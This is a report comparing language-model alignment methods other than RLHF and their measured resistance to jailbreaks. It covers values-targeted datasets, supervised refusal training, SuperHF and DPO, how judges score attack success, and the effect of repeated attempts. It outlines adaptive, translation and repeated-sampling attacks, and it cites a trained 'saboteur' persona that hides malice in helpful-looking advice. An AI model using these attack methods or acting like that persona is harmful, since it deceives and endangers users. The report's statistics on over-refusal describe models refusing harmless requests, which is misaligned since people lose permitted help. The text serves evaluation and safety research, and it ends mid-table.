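# Alignment Methods for Language Models Other Than RLHF, and How Well They Resist Adversarial Prompts

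## What RLHF is, what counts as an alternative, and how resistance to adversarial prompts is measured

Aligning a language model means making it behave according to the values and intentions its developers or users have chosen. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The many alternatives include writing a small set of example answers that express stated values, changing the text a model first learns from, having another model apply written principles, and training on known attacks. Whatever the method, some people will write adversarial prompts to get around it, and a model's behavior with ordinary users doesn't show how well it will resist them.

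### From raw text to RLHF

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text the way such text usually continues. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions. Some developers then add midtraining on a smaller, selected mix of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using examples of good answers or rewards for them. Training the model to reproduce the examples is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

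Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

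The second step replaces writing with comparing. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into pairs: this answer over that one. The pairs train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt x with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, training lowers the loss

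−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where r is the reward model's number and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. Contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learns a rough average of opinions.

Only in the third step does reinforcement learning come in. The model answers a prompt (there were 31,000, with no human answers attached), the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Left alone this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only a predictor of human taste, and a model that chases its score hard enough can find answers that score well and that nobody would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The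 quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gives it, and β sets the price of drift. They also mixed in some further pretraining, to keep performance on standard language tasks from slipping.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained with RLHF, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the test used ordinary customer prompts, not prompts written to make the model misbehave. During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. RLHF teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests only to the extent that the people comparing its answers prefer refusals.

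### What counts as an alternative

This report counts a method as an alternative to RLHF if it does not use reinforcement learning to optimise the model against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. In their survey of earlier work, Ouyang and colleagues include two methods that clearly qualify because they need neither comparisons nor rewards. One is fine-tuning on a small values-targeted dataset, and the other is filtering harmful documents out of the pretraining text.

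Other methods keep part of RLHF. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons but drops the reinforcement learning, training directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Best-of-n selection samples n answers and returns the one that a scoring model ranks highest. It may keep the reward model, but it leaves the language model unchanged. Constitutional AI keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the human judge with a model that applies written principles. All of these strictly meet the definition of an alternative, but they are borderline because they share some of RLHF's problems, whether the inconsistency of human raters or the risk that a model learns to exploit flaws in a learned score.

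| Method | Stage | Source of the value signal | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Post-training | Human comparisons, through a reward model | Baseline |
| Values-targeted dataset | Post-training | Answers written to express a stated set of values | Alternative |
| Human demonstrations | Post-training | Example answers | Alternative |
| DPO | Post-training | Human comparisons, used directly | Borderline |
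| Context distillation | Post-training | A prompt whose effect the model learns to reproduce without it | Alternative |
| Best-of-n selection | When the model answers | A scoring model, often a reward model | Borderline |
| Task decomposition | Post-training | Human demonstrations or judgements on small parts of a task | Depends on how the parts are trained |
| Filtered or labelled pretraining data | Pretraining | Rules or classifiers that rate text | Alternative |
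| Documents about AI behaviour | Pretraining or midtraining | Descriptions of how an AI should act | Alternative |
| Constitutional AI | Post-training | A constitution, applied by a model | Borderline |
| Training on attacks | Post-training | Attacks paired with the behaviour developers want | Alternative |

In practice, developers combine these methods. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists RLHF, DPO and reinforcement learning from AI feedback as common forms of safety training, which developers use alongside safety datasets and manual testing. A commercial model's resistance to attack is therefore poor evidence that any single method works.

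### Searching for prompts that work

An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a model do what its training should prevent. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In prompt injection, a related problem, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Red teaming means searching for adversarial prompts to test a model.

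People are still very good at writing adversarial prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an online contest with more than 500 participants for *The Attacker Moves Second*. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

Because human effort is expensive, programs now do much of the searching for adversarial prompts. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system in which one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 3.7% (18,444) drew offensive replies. When reinforcement learning rewarded the question-writer for provoking offence, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word because the program kept exploiting one weakness. Later programs differ mainly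 in the access they need. Some use gradients computed inside the target model, while others have an attacking model rewrite its prompt after each exchange and need only the target's text (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

Benchmarks fix the set of harmful requests, so different laboratories at least test the same ones. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 forbidden prompts, each with a factual answer that a grader can check. Such care is less common than it should be. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden prompts about politics from another collection and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the provider's policy.

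Static and adaptive tests can use the same fixed list of requests. A static test also fixes the attack prompts, while an adaptive attack searches for prompts that work against the model or defence under test by proposing prompts, scoring the answers, keeping what works and trying again. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones.

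The gap between static and adaptive attacks persists in recent commercial models, though success rates are much lower. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried about 47,000 static disguises of harmful requests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and confirmed a jailbreak in 0.17% of attempts; an adaptive tree search reached 8.5%. Some of these comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive attack success rates of up to 50% against defences with low static rates, but the adaptive figure comes from 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability and the static one from 420. Even so, a low static score is only weak evidence of safety, because a developer can get one just by training against the list of prompts. Static tests are still useful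 for detecting weak models, which have high scores.

### How a judge counts a success

Researchers usually report the result of a test as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. A lower rate is safer. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which attempts count as successes. Because there are thousands of answers to read, a program, called the judge, usually makes this decision.

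The crudest judges look for stock phrases of refusal and count everything else as a success. Souly and colleagues checked several judges against 1,361 answers that people had rated on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and it tended to rank the attack methods in the reverse of the human order. Their own judge asks a language model whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing, with the last two rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

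score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A rambling answer that contains no refusal now scores close to zero. HarmBench uses a classifier trained for the purpose, and both judges came within about 0.01 of the human average in the same comparison.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a conclusion. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Phrase matching gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of eight attack methods. A judge following the StrongREJECT rules gave them 2.7%, the lowest. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review had only translated the request back into English.

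Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks made models less capable as well as more compliant, which explained much of the early overstatement of jailbreak success. This finding may apply only to models of that time, since the title of *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) states the opposite.

Studies disagree about how accurate the better judges are. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time on the larger dataset and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks. StrongREJECT and HarmBench agreed with people 89.5% and 88.3% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, reports that several judges performed close to chance. Much of the disagreement probably arises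 because the studies tested judges on different kinds of answers. The second study used only answers that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the flagged answers determine a reported success rate, and people found only 1,437 of them harmful.

Using several judges has limited benefit. Franco had five leading models judge 6,840 flagged answers, and the share they labeled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. He counted a jailbreak only when four of the five agreed, which is a stricter test, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

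Errors also distort comparisons between models. If the true success rate is α, a judge will on average report

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α).

Both of the judge's error rates can change with a model's style of answering. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

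### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%, even with the same model and prompt.

Real requests differ in difficulty, which changes how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time for half the requests on a list and never for the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each request, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a distribution of success probabilities instead of a single p.

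Sending the same request repeatedly can be enough to get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 times without changing the wording. Half of the requests got at least one answer that was harmful under the StrongREJECT rules. A published rate can therefore depend heavily on whether it allows one try or hundreds, and papers often mix the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the older one had only one. HarmBench avoids this problem by taking one answer per attack prompt. It also fixes answer length at 512 tokens, because length alone could change the rates in earlier work by up to 30%.

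More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never misbehaves but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, then by the same formula, sampling 100 answers per request produces a reported attack success rate of 63%. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on mass sampling looked the strongest, but it became the weakest after a correction for false positives.

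### Four properties to keep apart

Most alignment methods aim to produce good behaviour on ordinary prompts, which is also what Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured. Resistance to adversarial prompts is how well the same model, with its parameters unchanged, keeps behaving that way when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

Resistance to later fine-tuning is a separate property, because fine-tuning changes the model itself. Anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, note that fairly light fine-tuning can weaken or remove its refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them unintentionally. A model might resist every known jailbreak and still lose its refusals through fine-tuning, so the two kinds of resistance need separate tests.

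The fourth property is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. It needs to be reported alongside any attack success rate, since a model that refused everything would score zero. Franco's figures show how refusals can make a model look more resistant than it is. Tree search succeeded in 5.0% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the prompts each model answered, the rates were 9.7% and 10.1%. Refusing an attack is not a fault, but a separate test, using harmless requests that look dangerous, is needed to find out whether the model also refuses innocent questions.

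## Fine-tuning on small datasets written to express chosen values

To build a values-targeted dataset, developers write down the positions a model should take on sensitive subjects, then write a small number of example answers that follow those positions. They use these examples for supervised fine-tuning. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, where they fine-tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers.

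### The seven steps of PALMS

In the first step, Solaiman and Dennison chose eight topics: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, politics, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. In the second, they wrote a position on each. On health, for instance, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. On human characteristics, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness and likeability as subjective.

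The third step is to write the questions. Seventy of the 80 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and many had nothing to do with the eight topics (one asked why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). The other ten, including "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed categories in which the model had done badly at first.

In step four, somebody writes the answers. For the beauty question, Solaiman and Dennison outlined an answer: beauty is subjective, and people prefer different qualities. A professional writer turned the outline into a paragraph, calling attractiveness "a highly subjective measure" and noting that standards differ between cultures and generations, and that some people care most about faces and others about personality or body shape. The model is trained only on the question and the finished answer, not the outline. Answers ran from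 40 to 340 words, and the style guide asked for encyclopedic prose with no first person and no anecdotes. One of the researchers had written an earlier set of answers herself, but the model trained on them wrote poorly and seemed more biased.

Step five is a brief round of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The largest model went through the 80 examples twice in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates. The training loss weighted errors in predicting the answer ten times as heavily as errors in predicting the question.

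Steps six and seven are to evaluate the model and then correct the dataset. Solaiman and Dennison completed these steps once, and the ten targeted questions apparently came from that round.

The final evaluation used GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the values-targeted model, and a control model fine-tuned on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia. Each model answered 40 new questions, five per topic, three times. Three people, who did not know which model had produced each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the same answers for toxicity. In a separate test, the models completed phrases such as "She was very" 800 times each, with variants for gender, religion and race. The researchers recorded the most common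 descriptive word.

### What 80 examples changed

Averaged over the eight topics, the rating of the largest model rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The gains were uneven.

| Topic | Base model | Values-targeted model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
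| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Some of this pattern probably reflects how close the test questions were to the training data. The biggest gain was on human characteristics, where the test included the question "Who is the most beautiful person?" and the model had just been trained on what to say about beauty. Solaiman and Dennison published five of the ten targeted training questions, and none of the five concerns terrorism or sexual activity, the topics with the smallest gains. Still, by their count, 34 of the 40 test questions had no similar question in the training set, so the model must have generalised to some degree. They guess that fine-tuning draws out attitudes already present in GPT-3's pretraining text.

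The values-targeted models received higher ratings, but their answers were not always safe. When a question described a teacher's sexual abuse of a child, the largest base model defended the teacher. The values-targeted model identified the abuse and suggested people to tell, but it also told the child to "be very grateful" for having a choice.

The gain in ratings grew with model size, and toxicity scores also improved most in the largest models. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that bigger models will need fewer examples, but they did not test this across models. They varied the dataset size only for the 175-billion-parameter model, where features such as punctuation and answer length levelled off at around 60 examples.

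The control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the base and values-targeted models, so good prose alone helps a little. But the control snippets were passages of news and reference text with no questions, so a model trained on them never practises answering a question in a calm, balanced way. Some of the values-targeted models' advantage may come from that practice rather than from the particular positions in their training data. Training on answers in the same style that express different values would separate the two effects, and Solaiman and Dennison propose a control dataset with opposite values.

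Fine-tuning reduced general ability only slightly. The largest model's score changed by less than one percentage point on 11 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia (12 according to the paper's summary). The worst drop was 2.1 points, in adding six-digit numbers.

The word associations are harder to interpret. In the largest model, fine-tuning changed the top word for white people from "Supremacist" to "Canadians", and for Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which Solaiman and Dennison classify as a new bias. At 1.3 billion parameters, the top word for women changed from "Actress" to "Tomboy". Two of the smaller values-targeted models produced "Isil" and "Terrorism" for Muslims, though the base models of the same sizes had not. A single top word is a noisy measure (the largest values-targeted model's word for men was "Computer"), so none of these changes is strong evidence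 on its own. Together they suggest that fine-tuning on 80 well-written answers shifted the model's associations without reliably removing the bad ones.

### Resistance to adversarial prompts

All 40 test questions targeted weaknesses, and several were loaded, such as "Why are Muslims terrorists?" The test is therefore harder than a sample of everyday requests, but it is a fixed list in a single question-and-answer format. Nobody rephrased a question that had failed, pressed the model with a follow-up, or searched for wording that would bring back the old behaviour. The ratings are also averages, which can hide the one bad answer an attacker needs. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the announcement that accompanied the paper, lists robustness to "real-world prompt distributions" as an open question. The study is evidence of better behaviour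 on difficult questions, but it does not measure resistance to attack.

If 40 updates can move a model's positions this far, another 40 during later fine-tuning could presumably move them back. Solaiman and Dennison thought the method could in theory instil nearly any position, because GPT-3 had been trained on so much text.

Later researchers have trained models on value-specific data and then given them harmful prompts, with mixed results. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the least encouraging results in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to match 154 value profiles built from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include benevolence, power and hedonism. Most of the profiles came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. The models learned first to produce arguments that fit a profile, then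 to predict how strongly a person with that profile would agree with various statements. On 3,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the probability of a toxic continuation was 17.0% before fine-tuning and 30.9% on average afterwards. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered the probability to 4.9%.

Only five of the more than 8,000 training arguments scored above 50% for toxicity. Choi and colleagues instead attribute the harmful outputs to the values the arguments expressed. Models with more weight on hedonism gave more harmful answers about sexual content and physical harm, while those with more weight on power produced more hate speech but less deception. Telling a model to disregard a value linked to a type of harm reduced that harm, which supports their explanation. Training on thousands of one-sided arguments may also have contributed, whatever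 values they expressed. The content of the training data helps explain the contrast with PALMS. Solaiman and Dennison described how an assistant ought to behave, whereas Choi and colleagues copied what particular people care about, which often includes pleasure and status.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested 15 values on eight open models. They took existing pairs of better and worse answers, had a language model label the values in each answer, and kept the pairs in which only one answer expressed the target value. They then trained the models with DPO, always treating the answer that expressed the value as the better one. The datasets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy, far more than the 80 examples in PALMS. On about 500 plainly worded harmful instructions, models trained for empathy, honesty or respect for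 the law refused more often than the original models. Those trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity refused even less often.

It is unclear how much of this came from training, because Arora and colleagues measured refusals with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that also told the model to express the value. In models that had already been through post-training, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often they expressed the value. One Mistral model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers originally, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. Training on any of the values also made the models more validating towards users, a side effect that a test of refusals would not detect.

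Neither study used an attacker who adapts. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) came closer. The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas and had a larger model act out each persona to produce training answers. They then trained three small open models on those answers and on the models' own reflections about their character. Under prompts designed to break the role, the trained personas held up better than those created by a system prompt or by activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs. This is evidence that training embeds a character more deeply than instructions do. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the training made both good and bad personas persist. One of the 11 was a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice, a character that a safety team would not want to make robust.

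### Whose values the dataset states

Solaiman and Dennison, two researchers at an American company, wrote the positions used in PALMS. They based them on US and international human rights law, write that their choices reflect "a U.S. lens", and do not present them as universally valid. Some are local, such as the position on health, which rests partly on a California law on practising medicine without a licence. They also argue that silence on a subject like injustice would not be neutral, since "lack of a position is still a position".

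In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 itself for American values. Over 93% of its training text was in English. The researchers, who between them had lived in more than ten countries, asked it to summarise texts whose values conflict with majority opinion in the United States, running each test three to five times. GPT-3 summarised a section of Australia's firearms law as a warning about lost liberties, and a speech by Angela Merkel defending the admission of refugees as a case for limiting immigration. Almost every set of runs produced at least one summary whose values differed from those of the original text, often shifting towards views common in American surveys.

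The experiment was exploratory. The researchers chose the texts and judged the changes themselves, and some failures look more like comprehension errors than American opinion, such as the summary that described a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape. They consider approaches like PALMS beneficial, though they point out that 74% of its raters were white and that the process takes a lot of human labour.

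In principle, anyone who dislikes the values in the PALMS dataset could write another 80 answers. OpenAI planned for its customers to choose the exact values, within limits set by the company's charter. Solaiman and Dennison did not test whether this works by building a second dataset from another culture's positions. Choi and colleagues offer some evidence that fine-tuning can instil different sets of values, because their 154 fine-tuned models matched the target profiles more closely than a model given the profile only in its prompt. But all the profiles rest on one theory of values. The 140 that describe real people came from one European survey, and the researchers constructed the other 14 as extreme cases. If PALMS works by drawing out attitudes already in the pretraining text, it should work worst for cultures that the text barely covers, and Solaiman and Dennison list this among its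 limitations. They also worry that a position written on behalf of a large group can marginalise the minorities within it.

Ordinary training data carries values too, so developers can influence a model's values even without writing a dataset for that purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular general-purpose datasets and tracked their answers to 550 contested questions. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became much more neutral when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration. Later training on standard preference data changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in such data express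 nearly the same values. Preference training did change the model's stances when the researchers built pairs that clearly differed in values.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which compares models' answers with human survey responses, reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core of values, which may limit the variety that fine-tuning can draw on. Fine-tuning can move a model away from this core, but, as *Model vs. User* (2026) points out, it fixes the new values at training time. A developer whose users hold different values would need a separate model for each group, or a way to adjust values while the model is running.

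## Supervised learning from human demonstrations and preferences

The 80 answers in the PALMS dataset are demonstrations, which are good answers that a person writes and the model learns to reproduce. With thousands of demonstrations, the same kind of training turns a base model into a general assistant, and developers can include refusals of harmful requests among them. Supervised training can also use people's comparisons of answers, as RLHF does, but without reinforcement learning.

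### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration pairs a prompt x with an example answer y. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers the cross-entropy loss,

−log π(y | x) = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer and the sum runs over the answer's tokens yₜ. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and, once the first is in place, gives the second a probability of 0.25. The loss is then 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and training raises both probabilities to bring it down. Pretraining works the same way, but on text that nobody wrote as a model answer.

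InstructGPT's supervised stage in 2022 used contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. A year later, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on only 1,000 examples. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) cites LIMA's strong performance as evidence that a small set of high-quality examples can be enough. Human writing is expensive, so many researchers now take demonstrations from a larger model. The 52,000 answers in Alpaca, for example, came from an OpenAI model.

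Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model only on good answers. Raising the probability of a demonstrated answer lowers the combined probability of all other answers, but the loss doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from clumsy ones.

Fine-tuning only on demonstrations of helpfulness can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on Alpaca, with no safety examples. The attack success rate on HarmBench's harmful requests rose for all eight, from a range of 7–39% to 36–44%. The base models probably appeared safer partly because they sometimes failed to answer the question.

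### Adding refusals, and how many are enough

The usual remedy is to mix in safety examples, each of which pairs a harmful request with a refusal or another safe reply. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's published red-teaming questions, and GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. When fine-tuned without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or between 2% and 5% of the training data, reduced them substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

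The number of safety examples needed depends on the loss. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports that 100 harmful prompts can be enough when the loss also discourages harmful answers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations because the model quickly learned to write detailed safe responses. Meta then switched entirely to RLHF to teach the model more nuanced ones.

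Too many safety examples cause over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues' model, when trained with 2,000 of them, was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo. The problem persists in newer models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 20,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. The trained model gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts, but it also refused many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 34% of those in XSTest, a hand-written set, and 66% of those in OR-Bench, a larger, model-generated set.

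Lu and colleagues trace this to how learning spreads between prompts. When a model trains on a refusal of prompt x, its probability of refusing another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which is large when the same parameter changes affect the model's output for both prompts. In their measurements, K was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so each refusal the model learned also made it more likely to refuse the look-alikes. Refusals also became more likely for ordinary prompts. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training.

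Over-refusal may not require refusals in the training data. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* reports that it grew as models became safer, even when the dataset contained no refusals.

### Fine-tuning on the answers a reward model prefers

SuperHF, which Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, introduced, keeps RLHF's reward model but replaces the reinforcement learning with repeated supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, typically 16. The reward model scores them, and the language model trains for one step on the highest-scoring answer, y*. The updated model then writes new answers to the next prompts, and the cycle repeats. The loss is

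−log π(y* | x) + β KL(π₀ ‖ π).

The first term is the SFT loss on one of the model's own answers. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalises drift from the starting model π₀, much as RLHF does. When Mukobi and colleagues removed the second term, the model's rewards were highest, but its answers became very similar to one another.

In a comparison on LLaMA 7B using the same human preference data, SuperHF was much easier to train than RLHF. Across a range of settings, 37% of the RLHF runs broke down and only 15% increased the reward, whereas 85% of the SuperHF runs did. With good settings, the two methods were about equally stable. Starting from an SFT model, SuperHF reached a higher reward than RLHF and gave better-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but it took about six times as long to train.

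The experiment also included a model trained with plain SFT on the preferred answers from the reward model's training data. GPT-4, judging pairs of answers, rated this model above the RLHF models. This result is surprising, but Mukobi and colleagues spent months getting their RLHF code to perform acceptably, and better tuning might have helped. GPT-4's ratings were also inconsistent, placing Alpaca above the SFT model, SuperHF above Alpaca, and the SFT model above SuperHF.

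### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. The idea comes from solving the RLHF objective on paper. With β as the price of drift, the ideal model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

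r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

DPO puts this expression into RLHF's reward-model loss, −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the preferred answer. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)]).

Each log-ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since the start of training. Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-ratios are +2 for the better answer and −3 for the worse one. The better answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the worse one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. At the start of training both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was 0.69.

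DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38 in the example. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly therefore have less effect on training. Unlike SFT, DPO also trains the model to make a specific bad answer less likely, and in safety data that answer is usually harmful.

But the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5 and the same loss, even though the better answer would be less likely than when training began. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement, and Cherednichenko and Klypa observed it when they trained Google's Gemma 2 with DPO. The loss does not control whether the lost probability goes to good answers.

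Several variants try to correct such problems:

- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the loss with the squared distance between the difference in log-ratios and a fixed target. In the example the difference is 5, so with a target of 5 the loss would be zero and training would stop widening the gap.
- SafeDPO uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe. It reverses a pair if people preferred the unsafe answer to a safe one, discards pairs in which both are unsafe, and adds an offset to the margin when only one is safe.
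- Suan, Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, penalises drift from the starting model separately for each answer, which limits likelihood displacement.
- Balanced DPO (B-DPO), from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, estimates how strongly the model associates each answer with its prompt. It then gives less weight to the answer with the stronger association, to prevent the model from memorising it.

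### Measured resistance to adversarial prompts

Training on refusal examples works best against requests like those in the examples. Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The model then complied with 2% of the direct requests in AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. On four benchmarks that Kim and Kim describe as jailbreak-style, it complied with 11% (JailbreakBench), 19% (WildJailbreak), 25% (HarmBench) and 27% (SORRY-Bench). HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain many plainly worded requests, so their higher rates may partly reflect a wider range of subjects. WildJailbreak is a clearer test of disguised requests. Mistral 7B did slightly better after the same training, complying with 1% of requests on AdvBench and 16% on WildJailbreak. All of these tests use fixed prompts, and an attacker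 who adapted to the models would probably succeed more often.

Cherednichenko and Klypa used SFT on Alpaca, then DPO on about 27,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The ranges below cover their eight models.

| Training | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Over-refusal on OR-Bench |
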